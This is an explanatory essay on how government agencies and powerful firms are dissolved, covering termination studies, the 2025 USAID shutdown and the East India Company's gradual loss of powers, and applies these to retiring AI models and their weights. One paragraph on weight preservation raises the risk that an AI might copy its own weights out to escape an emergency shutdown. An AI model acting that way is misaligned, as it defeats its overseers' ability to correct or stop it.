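# What the dissolution of powerful organizations shows about shutting down entrenched systems, including AI

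## What it means to end an organization or an AI system

An organization can end when the legislature that created it abolishes it, a court orders it to break up, its clients leave, or its creditors force the sale of everything it owns. Some organizations are far harder to end than others, and the same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. Once companies and governments rely on an AI system, who could take it out of use, and what would be lost if they did? Powerful organizations that ended are one source of evidence.

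An organization can end while its *function*, the work it does for others, continues, so any comparison has to treat the two separately. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes how Republicans, after winning Congress in the 1994 elections on a promise to cut government, eliminated the Bureau of Mines, a science agency in the US Interior Department, along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service, another science agency in the department, also stopped being an independent agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

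An organization can also survive but lose some of its functions. After the 2010 election, British ministers reportedly considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency. They kept it but moved food labelling and authenticity back to ordinary departments. When horse meat turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes, as Greasley and Hanretty (2016) recount in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*.

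*Dissolution* is the legal end of an organization, whether or not its work continues. Congress dissolved the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, in 1995. *Succession* is the transfer of functions, staff or assets from an ended organization to another. When Congress dissolved the commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. *Liquidation* is the sale of an organization's assets to pay its creditors, after which the organization stops operating. A bankrupt furniture chain, for example, might sell its stock, vans and leases and then close.

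*Entrenchment* means that something is hard to end because others depend on it or defend it. In the 1990s, for example, Republicans wanted to abolish the Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy, but failed. A *substitute* is another provider that can take over a function in the time available and at acceptable quality. A second hospital is a substitute for a town's first only if it has enough beds. *Exit cost* is the money, time and performance a user loses by leaving a provider. A software firm that has to retest its whole product before switching AI models has an exit cost even if the new model is cheaper. A *wind-down* is a period in which an organization or system still runs while its functions are moved or ended. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced on June 3, 2026 that it would shut down its Agent Builder product on November 30, giving developers 180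 days to move.

### When has an organization ended?

A private company has ended when it is no longer in business, though mergers and takeovers can make this unclear. It is much harder to tell when a government agency has ended, because politicians reorganize agencies all the time. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies of why agencies survive or end and found that the researchers did not agree on what counts as an agency's end.

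Researchers disagree about what counts as an ending because they study different questions. Those who study how politicians control the state tend to count almost any structural change, sometimes even a new name. When the Dutch government renamed its Air Traffic Security body Air Traffic Control Netherlands in 1998, the same organization carried on, but on this view its previous form had ended. Researchers who study agencies as institutions with a history of their own count only a complete disbanding. They see the Tennessee Valley Authority as one organization that adapted, although it began with flood control, soil erosion and hydroelectric power and became a nuclear power operator some fifty years later.

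Kuipers and her colleagues ranked the twelve studies by how they defined termination, from definitions that favor finding stability to those that favor finding discontinuity. Where they could calculate a yearly termination rate, it was 0.4% for the study at the stability end and 3.1% for the study at the discontinuity end. The studies cover different agencies in different periods, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap, and the rates in between don't rise steadily along the ranking. Still, the nearly eightfold difference is a reason to be careful about quoting a single "death rate" for government agencies.

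Two British studies near the discontinuity end offer an imperfect test of how much the definition matters, because they covered different sets of agencies over different periods. Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 arm's-length agencies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) between 1985 and 2008. They counted abolition, merger and renaming as endings, and 58% of their sample ended. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015) studied the UK's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. They did not count a change of name alone, but counted an agency as ended when its governance structure ended, meaning the defined roles of its top managers and the arrangements for holding them to account. By that rule, 109 of 153 agencies ended, or 71%.

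Kuipers and colleagues suspect that the figure is so high because the definition favors discontinuity. They may be right, but Greasley and Hanretty left executive agencies out of their data because those bodies exist to deliver services efficiently rather than to be independent of ministers. The two samples therefore cover different kinds of organization. Executive agencies may be easier to end, so the thirteen-point gap can't be used to measure the effect of the definition.

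Britain's Apple and Pear Research Council paid for research out of a levy on growers. In 2003 the government dissolved it and extended the remit of another body, the Horticultural Development Council, to cover apples and pears. Apple growers might have noticed little change. Greasley and Hanretty record the fruit council as abolished and the horticultural one as surviving. *Organizational Demography* (2017), an encyclopedia entry by Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, limits "termination" to full abolition, merger or a split into new bodies. It classes absorption by another organization as a "transition", a wider category that includes terminations and many other changes. The same event is therefore a termination if it is described as a merger, but only a transition if it is described as an absorption.

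Greasley and Hanretty use a broad definition because, they argue, an agency's reputation attaches to a particular named body with a track record, and a replacement has to earn trust again even if the policy stays the same. That is a real loss when the agency is, for example, a regulator whose promises investors rely on, but the work itself doesn't necessarily change much. James and colleagues found that replacement agencies performed no better than the ones ministers had terminated.

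In *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, the political scientist Brian Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ceased to exist if its legal identity is gone but its former staff carry on the same functions under a new legal entity. He avoids this question by tracking the staff, using about 200 million US employment records from 1974 to 2016 that show who was on the federal payroll and at what salary. He found that when Congress ended an agency after a perceived failure, there was usually no discernible effect on the staff's jobs or pay.

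His two detailed cases had opposite outcomes. The Renegotiation Board recovered excess profits from defense contractors. Its legal authorization lapsed in 1976, but Congress kept funding it until March 1979, and it went on issuing rules and recovering money although its legal authority was unclear. The staff disbanded when the funding stopped. The Commodity Exchange Authority, a futures regulator inside the Department of Agriculture, also drew heavy criticism in the early 1970s. In 1974 Congress replaced it with the new, more powerful Commodity Futures Trading Commission and transferred the staff, who one commentator suggested were delighted.

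Kuipers and her colleagues propose dropping the language of life and death and recording each kind of transition separately. Yesilkagit (2021) later took up that approach in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, treating the three events in the title as competing outcomes. The two main questions in judging a shutdown are whether the legal body still exists and whether its function has stopped.

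### Five levels of ending an AI system

Ending an AI system raises more questions than ending an organization, because an AI model is a file. A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run it. *Decommissioning* an AI system means taking it out of use, which can happen at five levels: removal from one user's workflow, withdrawal of access, retirement of a model version, deletion of the weights, and closure of the developer. Succeeding at one level does not guarantee success at the others.

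Removal from a workflow is the narrowest kind of ending. A newspaper might stop using a model to summarize its archive, for example, while every other customer keeps using it. Even this can be awkward if the user doesn't know where the model is being used. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an October article on the technology site Digital Matters, warned website owners that an AI plug-in in their publishing software might be running on GPT-4o mini. A site owner could therefore depend on the model without having chosen it. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4o mini from its API, through which other firms' software calls its models, on January 14, 2027.

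Withdrawing access to a model stops people from using it, but the model still exists. The order can come from outside the company. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, in June 2026. By late November, Anthropic listed the model as active, with retirement no sooner than June 2027, so the withdrawal had not ended it.

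A company can also end access to a model in one product and keep it in another. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move uses such as creative ideation, an exit cost in the sense above, and preferred the older model's manner. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI called this a retirement, but businesses could still use the model through the API.

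Retiring a model version, in the fuller sense, means that the developer stops serving it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page describes four stages. An "active" model has full support, and a "legacy" model gets no more updates. A "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Requests to a "retired" model fail. Customers get at least 60 days' notice before retirement. Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on November 23, 2026 and set its retirement for January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later.

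Those dates apply only to the platforms that Anthropic runs. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud offerings set their own schedules, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another. Anthropic has also made an exception to its own definition. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

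Deleting a model's weights is a separate act from retiring it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could make old models available again. Opponents of the Renegotiation Board in Congress similarly said they were only "mothballing" it until the next war, and the Senate passed a bill that would have let the president revive it. But a retired model is much easier to bring back than a closed agency, because its weights stay unchanged in storage, while an agency's former staff find other jobs and forget things.

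Keeping a retired model's weights is convenient if the retirement was a mistake, but it could be dangerous if the model was the reason for the shutdown. Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that a developer might have to shut down an AI in an emergency. Keeping the weights could then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out. One reply to him proposes isolating the weights offline, as with the remaining vials of smallpox. Isolation would make theft harder, but both isolation and deletion help only if no other copies exist. Once a developer has published a model's weights, erasing its own copy changes very little.

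Closing an AI developer may leave the fate of its models undecided, even though it seems like the most complete ending. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a promise to keep model weights for the lifetime of a company ties the models' fate to the company's. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the storage. Without such an arrangement, the weights might be lost when the company closes, or a liquidator might sell them with the other assets to a buyer who could run the model again.

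Which level matters depends on why someone wants the system gone. An office that finds a model unreliable only needs to stop using it. If people worry that the model is dangerous in anyone's hands, even the developer's bankruptcy is not enough while a usable copy exists.

### The historical cases

The British Parliament stripped the East India Company, a trading company that had come to rule much of India, of its powers in stages and dissolved it in 1874. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining, into separate companies. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 when its clients left during a criminal case over its work for the energy company Enron. Between 1990 and 1994 a public agency, the Treuhandanstalt, sold or liquidated most of East Germany's state enterprises. China's government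 closed, merged or sold many of its loss-making enterprises from the 1990s onward. Large banks differ from these cases because regulators began requiring them to plan their own closure after the 2008 financial crisis, and most of those plans have never been used in a real failure.

Apart from the banks, these cases are on the list because the organizations ended. They can show how an ending worked, who resisted it and who bore the losses, but not how often such attempts fail. A list like this would leave out failures such as the Republican attempt to abolish the Department of Education in the 1990s. Research on government agencies has had the opposite problem. In a well-known 1976 study, Herbert Kaufman took agencies that existed in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Lewis points out that this method missed every agency created and closed between those dates, and so made agencies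 look more durable than they were.

The lack of failed attempts on the list also weakens any claim about what makes a shutdown succeed. Even if every organization on the list had a successor ready to take over its work, that wouldn't show that having a successor helps, because the failed attempts might have had successors too.

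## How often organizations are ended and what protects them

Researchers can estimate how often organizations end by following a whole group of them, including the survivors. The best records cover government agencies. An appendix to the US government's official manual lists the federal agencies ended since 1933.

### How often agencies end

In Kaufman's study, 27 of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15%, were gone by 1973. Lewis followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onward, of which 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives that share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%.

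The two shares aren't directly comparable, because Kaufman's agencies had fifty years in which to end and some of Lewis's had only one or two. A *hazard rate*, the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then, accounts for this difference. Lewis's data contain one observation for each agency in each year, or 6,550 agency-years. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from 1972 to 1995, contributes 23 of them. Dividing 251 endings by 6,550 gives a hazard of about 3.8% a year. At that rate, about one in seven agencies would last fifty years. The hazard for Kaufman's agencies is only about 0.3% a year.

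Much of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from which agencies they studied. Kaufman started with agencies that had survived until 1923 and missed those created and ended between his two dates, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

The rate also depends on what counts as an ending. In 1949 the National Archives lost its independence and got a new name and extra duties. Lewis treats the result as a new agency. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) treats it as the same one, because the same leader and staff carried on in the same building. That study followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011, and 74 of them ended, a rate of about 1.5% a year. This is between Lewis's and Kaufman's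 figures. Lewis's rate is probably the best starting point for a newly created agency, and Kaufman's for a long-established bureau in a large department.

### New leaders and old agencies

Lewis argues that agencies end mainly because of political turnover. Opponents who failed to stop an agency's creation try to end it when they gain power. After Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its work to two other agencies. The bureau's cotton price forecasts had annoyed some members of Congress, and its survey in Mississippi that touched on race had annoyed southern conservatives.

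Lewis estimated how much each political change multiplies the hazard rate. The hazard rises by about 67% when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubles when one party holds both Congress and the White House, and more than triples when control of both passes from one party to the other.

Some of Lewis's party effect could be the effect of a new leader, since a change of party always brings a new president. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that agencies became especially vulnerable once the president who founded them had left, whichever party the successor came from. In Britain, James and colleagues similarly found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, and more so when an agency drew heavy media attention.

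### Learning about an agency before closing it

An older theory, associated with the economist Anthony Downs, held that agencies are most at risk just after they are created and grow steadily safer as they win loyal clients. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a different pattern. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how often it will bungle its work or defy the politician's wishes, and learns this only from occasional costly incidents, such as a scandal.

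Let Z(t) be the total losses an agency has caused by age t, and let λ be the losses that an average agency causes each year. The politician tracks the difference between them:

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

The politician closes the agency the first time S(t) passes the barrier C + W, where C is the cost of closing the agency and W is the value of waiting for more evidence. W is positive because a mistaken closure is almost impossible to undo.

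Suppose an average agency causes one unit of loss a year, and an agency is closed when its total loss reaches a barrier five units above the average. An agency that causes two units a year exceeds the average by one more unit each year, so it reaches the barrier after about five years. An agency that causes half a unit a year falls further below the barrier and may never be closed. The risk of closure therefore starts near zero, when nobody has any evidence, rises as the bad agencies reach the barrier, and falls once most of them have gone.

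The second prediction comes from C, the cost of closing an agency, which includes severance, moving staff, setting up a replacement and often buying off the agency's supporters. A higher C raises the barrier, so fewer agencies reach it. Carpenter and Lewis argue that these upfront costs are hardest to bear when money is short, so budget deficits should protect agencies. This is surprising because politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money, but the savings can be small. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, defended it by citing an official estimate that an earlier abolition plan would have saved just $3.5 million.

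The evidence on age is fairly good. Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on a cleaned-up version of Lewis's data, with 398 agencies. The raw hazard of termination peaked at about five years. Their fitted curves put the peak between five and twelve years, and they give five in their abstract but twelve in their conclusion. The early rise is less certain than the later fall. When they estimated each year separately, the hazard was lower in the first year than in the fifth, but the difference was significant only at the loose 10% level. Still, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also found that the hazard rises and then falls, using a partly overlapping set of agencies. Agencies aged three to nine faced roughly three times the hazard of younger ones.

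The hump doesn't prove that politicians are learning, though. If founding presidents protect their own agencies, the risk of closure would also rise a few years after an agency is created, when those presidents leave office. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for a change of party but not for a new president from the same party. They also didn't test the model's most direct prediction, that closures come soon after visible failures.

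The evidence on deficits is weaker. In Carpenter and Lewis's main analysis, an agency that always operated under large deficits was over 15 percentage points more likely to reach age fifty than one that always operated under surpluses. But governments with money to spare may also create large new agencies that absorb older ones, as happened when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four agencies. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the deficit effect shrank and was no longer significant in one of their three models and borderline in the other two. Contrary to their expectations, closures were more likely when unemployment was high. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found no clear effect of federal revenue, but they did find that closures became more likely as the number of independent agencies grew beyond 66. They interpret this as competition for limited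 money and attention, which fits the older view that scarcity causes agencies to close.

### What protects an agency?

Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that the quarter of agencies with the smallest budgets faced more than three times the hazard of being ended that the rest did. It is less clear that size protects agencies above that level. Lewis found that agencies with their own line in the federal budget were not clearly safer than others, although a budget line is a crude measure of size.

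A basis in statute protects agencies more reliably. Lewis found that agencies created by an act of Congress were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. Kaufman had found no such difference, but with only 27 endings he would have struggled to detect one. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues ranked agencies by legal basis on a four-step scale, from an act of Congress down to a departmental order, and each step down raised the hazard of being ended by more than half.

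Formal independence protects agencies less than its designers hope. Congress often puts a board in charge of an agency, instead of a single head, to limit politicians' influence. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found no clear evidence that having a board or its own revenue protects an agency, but James and colleagues found that British agencies less dependent on the government budget had some protection.

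A few cases suggest that supporters can save an agency. *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment all ended. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which Shockley credits to an active network of organizations that rallied political support for it. That is plausible, but other explanations could fit equally well because the study covers only four cases whose outcomes were already known.

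Good performance seems to offer little protection. James and colleagues found that British agencies that missed their official targets were no more likely to end than agencies that met them. This is a problem for the learning model, because a minister who was learning which agencies were bad should have learned something from whether they met their targets. Carpenter and Lewis could reply that politicians learn from public failures and don't read performance tables.

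Adapting early doesn't seem to help either. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that US agencies that revised their stated mission in the two years before a relevant law changed were more likely to end, while those that revised it afterwards were less likely to. Perhaps early revisions draw unwelcome attention, or perhaps agencies already in trouble are the ones that rewrite their missions.

### The US closures of 2025 and 2026

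These studies all count endings, so none shows how often attempts to end an agency fail. In early 2025, under the second Trump administration, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, tried to shut several small agencies without going to Congress. It put on leave almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, which runs community service programs, and the entire staff of the Institute of Museum and Library Services. Judges ordered much of this reversed, as Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* recounts.

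President Trump then asked Congress to eliminate 46 programs in the 2026 budget, and Congress kept 44 of them. AmeriCorps, for which he had requested no money, got $1.25 billion. The two exceptions were a relocation office for Navajo and Hopi families, which had largely finished its work, and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had already closed after Congress took away its funding in July 2025.

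The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was by far the largest body to stop work. It had run American foreign aid since 1961 and had about $45 billion to spend in its last full year. The administration cancelled 83% of its programs, dismissed nearly all of its staff or placed them on leave, and handed what remained to the State Department on July 1, 2025. But the statute establishing USAID was still in force in February 2026. Carpenter and Lewis counted only legal endings, partly because they thought agencies rarely ended in practice while surviving in law, so USAID would not yet have counted as ended under their rule.

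Most of the supposed protections explain poorly which agencies were ended. USAID was ended despite being huge and more than sixty years old, while much smaller agencies survived. Political turnover explains why the administration chose its targets but not which of them ended. USAID, public broadcasting and AmeriCorps all began under Democratic presidents with Democratic Congresses, and all faced a Republican president with a Republican Congress. Supporters' networks explain the outcomes a little better, since most of the people USAID served live abroad and can't vote in American elections. But public broadcasting lost its funding even though it had stations and listeners across the country.

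The clearest difference was whether Congress had agreed to take back the money. Wake Up To Politics points to a 1974 law that lets a president ask Congress to cancel spending it has already approved. Trump used it in 2025 to request cuts to foreign aid and public broadcasting, and Congress agreed. This was easier than winning the same cuts in the annual budget, because the Senate can pass such a request by a simple majority, while ordinary spending bills normally need sixty votes. For USAID, the vote didn't start the closure, since it came months after the stop-work order, but it made the closure harder to reverse.

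Independent funding only partly protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so Congress can't cut it off just by leaving the bureau out of a spending bill. But the bureau's director has to request the money, and the administration's director didn't. A judge ruled that this was an illegal attempt to close the bureau by other means. In January 2026 he requested $145 million but said he disagreed with the judge's ruling.

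### What happened when USAID's work stopped

USAID closed without a wind-down period. In *The Economic Impact of the USAID Shutdown*, Nicolini and Sabatini (2026) describe how organizations running its projects learned, typically by email on January 28, 2025, that they had to stop all work immediately. They had no time to find other donors. Food and medicine already in transit stopped at ports.

Some of the work continued under the State Department, which took over the remaining 17% of programs. The cancelled programs were smaller on average than those kept. Devex's *Has USAID spending been cut by less than we thought?* reports an estimate, based on leaked lists, that the cancellations cut spending by about 34%. Closure also cost money, much as Carpenter and Lewis's model assumes. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that cancelling a contract can trigger significant payments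 under its terms.

The number of deaths is disputed. Musk and Secretary of State Marco Rubio have both said that no deaths have been linked to the cuts. Daniel, Augustine and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts*, spoke to the parents of three children who died after losing USAID-supported medical services. Associated Press reporters also linked deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia to the cuts, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID and the deadly impacts* (2026). Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, put the toll from reduced spending at 500,000 to 1,000,000, a projection from the size of the cuts rather than a count of deaths. A full count may never exist, partly because many of the people who collected mortality data lost their jobs in the cuts.

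Other harms are easier to measure. Nicolini and Sabatini compared places in Africa that had received a lot of USAID money with those that had received less, before and after the shutdown. Satellite readings of night-time light, a rough sign of economic activity, fell near 1,374 project sites, and the effect disappeared by 25 kilometers. The effect was small, with heavily funded sites (the 75th percentile) dimming by about 2% relative to lightly funded ones (the 25th). Severe food insecurity also rose in areas that had relied on USAID's humanitarian aid. This increase was larger in the second half-year than in the first, which would make sense if local food stocks were running down.

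Violence also rose, according to a similar comparison of 870 African regions described in Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (2026). Conflict events increased by about 12.3% in the regions that had depended most on USAID. In the eleven months before the cuts, the trend in those regions had not differed from the trend in the others. The researchers did not establish what caused each event. One of them, Austin Wright, told Daniel (2026) that the damage "would not simply undo itself" even if the aid returned, because recent conflict tends to lead to more.

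The most detailed evidence comes from *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention* (Saito, Farahani and colleagues, 2025), which tracked 165 clinics that treat HIV in four African countries. A different US agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, funded these clinics, and they could resume work after less than three weeks. But in Zambia, weekly HIV tests fell from about 3,360 before the stop to 2,345 during it, then to 2,195 after work resumed. New treatments fell by 17%. One reason was that USAID had paid for separate community programs that found patients and sent them to the clinics, and most of those programs never restarted. Testing fell by a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo too, although a rebel advance there probably caused part of the drop.

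In South Sudan, testing and treatment barely changed. The clinics there didn't rely on USAID programs for referrals, and they had extra supplies on hand in case a presidential election led to unrest.

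## Removing powers in stages and paying the owners: the East India Company

Unlike USAID, which closed within months, the East India Company lost its powers over about a hundred years, beginning in 1773. For the last forty of those years, its owners received a guaranteed dividend. English merchants had founded the Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and in 1765 it began collecting Bengal's taxes. By 1856, according to the UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the Company or its local allies ruled the whole Indian subcontinent up to the Himalayas. The Company also had its own army.

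### Supervision first, then trade

In 1772 the Company ran short of cash and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and attached conditions. The directors, the committee of shareholders who ran the Company from London, had to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue, war and administration. Parliament also chose the first governor-general of Bengal and his council, though the Company still governed.

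Ten years later, in 1783, the politician Charles James Fox proposed a much bolder change. His bill would have replaced the directors with commissioners named by Parliament, who would control both the Company's territories and its trade. The Company campaigned against the bill, and King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it. The bill failed and the government fell. William Pitt's Act of 1784 left the directors in place and put a Board of Control, a small group of ministers and royal advisers, above them. The Board could rewrite the directors' orders on government, war and taxes. The directors kept control of the trade and their *patronage*, the right to give out jobs in India.

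Parliament renewed the Company's charter for only twenty years at a time, so it could remove some of the Company's powers at each renewal. In 1813 it opened trade between Britain and India to other British merchants, but let the Company keep its monopoly on trade with China, including tea. In 1833 Parliament ended that monopoly too and made the Company close its commercial business, and private merchants took over its trade.

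The Company no longer traded, but under the UK Parliament's *Government Of India Act, 1833*, it went on governing India for another twenty years. It held its property in trust for the Crown, and the Board of Control had full authority over its government there. According to The Victorian Web, James Silk Buckingham, an MP whom the Company had once expelled from India, thought it "preposterous" to leave an empire of a hundred million people to a joint-stock association. *Changes of 1833*, a nineteenth-century history sympathetic to the Company, reports that Charles Grant, the minister in charge, thought the arrangement useful because the Company kept British party politics out of India.

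### The bargain of 1833

The Company's commercial property belonged to its shareholders, so Parliament had to compensate them. An MP who owned some of the stock recalled the terms in an 1860 debate recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The Company surrendered commercial assets worth more than £15 million. In return, its owners received 10.5% a year on their stock, paid from Indian revenues, and a promise of £12 million at the end. Parliament could buy them out after forty years at £200 per £100 of stock. To help pay for this, the Company placed £2 million in a Security Fund, which the commissioners for the national debt were to invest.

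The stock came to £6 million, which gives both of the main sums:

yearly dividend = 10.5% × £6,000,000 = £630,000

cost of redemption = 2 × £6,000,000 = £12,000,000

The fund had to multiply by six in forty years. If it grew at a steady rate r, then:

£2,000,000 × (1 + r)^40 = £12,000,000

r = 6^(1/40) − 1 ≈ 4.6% a year

The directors thought £2 million was too little and asked for about £3 million, which would have needed a return of only 3.5%. Ministers refused, but agreed that the fund could also secure the yearly dividends. The directors also asked that Parliament see their protest whenever the Board of Control overruled them. Ministers refused this too, and the directors gave way on both points.

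By the Company's own valuation, the shareholders received roughly what their assets were worth. At an interest rate of 4%, forty years of dividends and £12 million at the end were worth about £15 million in 1834, and the Company later valued the assets it had surrendered at £15,858,000. The deal looks generous only if the assets didn't really belong to the shareholders. There was some reason to think they didn't, since the Company had for decades used Indian tax money to buy goods for export.

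Some of the owners did not want their dividend to come from Indian revenues. Over seven days of debate on the terms, the owners voted down an amendment against making £630,000 a year "a burden upon the people of India". Another amendment proposed that the Company should invest its own property in public funds and live off the income, but its mover withdrew it. Concern for Indians was probably not the only motive, because shareholders who relied on Indian revenues would be in trouble if Britain ever lost India.

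Few members of the House of Commons took part. Thomas Macaulay, an MP who worked on the bill, complained that fewer members came to hear Grant's proposals than usually attended for a local road bill. A magazine of the time reported that often fewer than forty members were present, and that some of them seemed to be asleep.

The settlement also let the owners demand their £200 per £100 without waiting if Parliament took away the Company's government of India before 1874, as a minister explained in an 1852 debate reported in Dickens Journals Online. From 1834 onward, the shareholders would therefore get their money whether or not the Company went on ruling. Parliament had bought them out, whereas Standard Oil's shareholders later kept their stakes in the companies that replaced it.

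### Losing patronage in 1853

When the charter next came up for renewal, few people in power wanted to end the Company's rule. The minister who opened the 1852 debate described rising revenue and trade and said the 1833 Act had worked well. Lord John Russell, who had been prime minister until that February, broadly favored renewing the charter. An MP called Anstey proposed an amendment to send a commission to India first, partly to find out what Indians wanted. The Commons rejected it without a formal vote.

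The UK Parliament's *Charter Act 1853* took away the directors' most valuable remaining privilege, which was choosing the young men who entered the Indian civil service. Those posts now went to the winners of competitive examinations, though the directors could still nominate army cadets. The Act also reduced the number of directors to eighteen and let the Crown appoint some of them.

Less noticeably, the Act had no end date. Earlier charters had run for twenty years, but this one left India with the Company "until Parliament shall otherwise provide", so Parliament no longer had to wait for an expiry date before acting. MPs showed little sign of meaning this as a first step toward abolition. A speaker quoted in Dickens Journals Online said the bill's main principle was to preserve the Company.

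### Mill's petition

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. The Company's army put it down with great brutality. Before the fighting ended, the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the directors that he intended to transfer the government of India to the Crown.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked in the Company's London office since 1823, drafted its petition to Parliament. The shareholders adopted the petition after several days of debate, with very few dissenting. Thomas Baring, the MP who presented it, read out its contents on February 9, 1858, and Hansard summarizes what he read.

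Mill's best argument was that if the government of India had failed, it made no sense to abolish the Company, which could not have been mainly at fault, and give all its powers to the minister at the Board of Control, whose office had made the decisions. The minister had had the final say in Indian affairs since the 1780s. He could order the directors to take up any subject and overrule whatever they wrote. Mill also pointed out that ministers had made no charge against the Company and had held no inquiry, although Parliament had examined and renewed the system less than five years before.

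Mill also warned against abolishing the Company during the fighting. Indians knew British rule as the Company's rule. If Britain abolished the Company while sending in large numbers of troops, and while English newspapers complained that the government had been too considerate toward Indians, people might conclude that Britain meant to interfere with their religions. Mill thought a general rising could follow. He asked Parliament to wait until the fighting was over and to hold a full inquiry.

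The last part of the petition was about what should replace the directors if Parliament went ahead. Mill expected a minister to know little about India and face constant pressure from people with something to gain. A council of experts could protect him from this, but only if it was independent. Most of its members should therefore be chosen by someone other than the minister, and he should have to give written reasons for overruling them. A council he could ignore would be worse than none, because it would make his decisions look prudent and expert when they were not. The council should also draft the orders sent to India, because people think harder when they have to propose something than when they only have to agree to it.

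Palmerston replied when he introduced his bill on February 12. According to The Spectator, he complained that two bodies in different parts of London shared responsibility for India, but he did not accuse the Company of wrongdoing. Important despatches went back and forth between the two bodies by cab and ended in compromises that satisfied neither. He also said the bill would change the government in London but nothing in India, which partly answered Mill's warning about a rising. Colonel Sykes, who had been connected with the directors for nearly eighteen years, defended the Company in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Adjourned debate third night*. He quoted Palmerston as saying that checks and counter-checks paralyzed the machine.

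Although Mill's point about blame was a good defense of the Company's record, it was a poor reason to keep the Company. If the minister already decided everything important, he could presumably govern without the directors. The case for an independent check was stronger, because even advisers who can't overrule a minister can make him explain his decisions.

The Commons supported Palmerston by a large majority on February 18. Within days he lost a vote on an unrelated bill and resigned. The new government included several people who had opposed the transfer, but it took up the plan anyway. The Spectator reported that Benjamin Disraeli, who introduced the new government's version in March, said the February vote had itself made it impossible for the Company to deal with the dangers that remained. The Commons had weakened the Company by announcing that it meant to end its rule, and this made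 the transfer more urgent.

The petition failed on its main point, but Parliament adopted some of what Mill had asked for. Palmerston had proposed a council of eight, all nominated by the Crown for eight years. *An Act for the better Government of India*, which became law on August 2, 1858, created a council of fifteen and let the Company's directors elect seven of the first members from among themselves and former directors. A member could be removed only after a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The Secretary of State for India, the new minister in charge, had to record his reasons when he overruled a majority of the council, and he needed a majority to spend Indian revenue. He kept the power to draft orders, however, and could send urgent or secret ones without consulting the council. The Act followed rival bills and months of debate, so Mill does not deserve all the credit for these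 safeguards. He turned down a seat on the council.

### The soldiers who refused the transfer

The most damaging resistance came from the Company's European soldiers. In November 1858 Lord Canning, the governor-general, read out the Queen's proclamation at Allahabad and congratulated four cavalry regiments on joining the royal forces. Brereton, in *The White Mutiny*, calls the congratulations a little premature, because a royal commission was still debating the terms of the transfer and nobody had asked the men.

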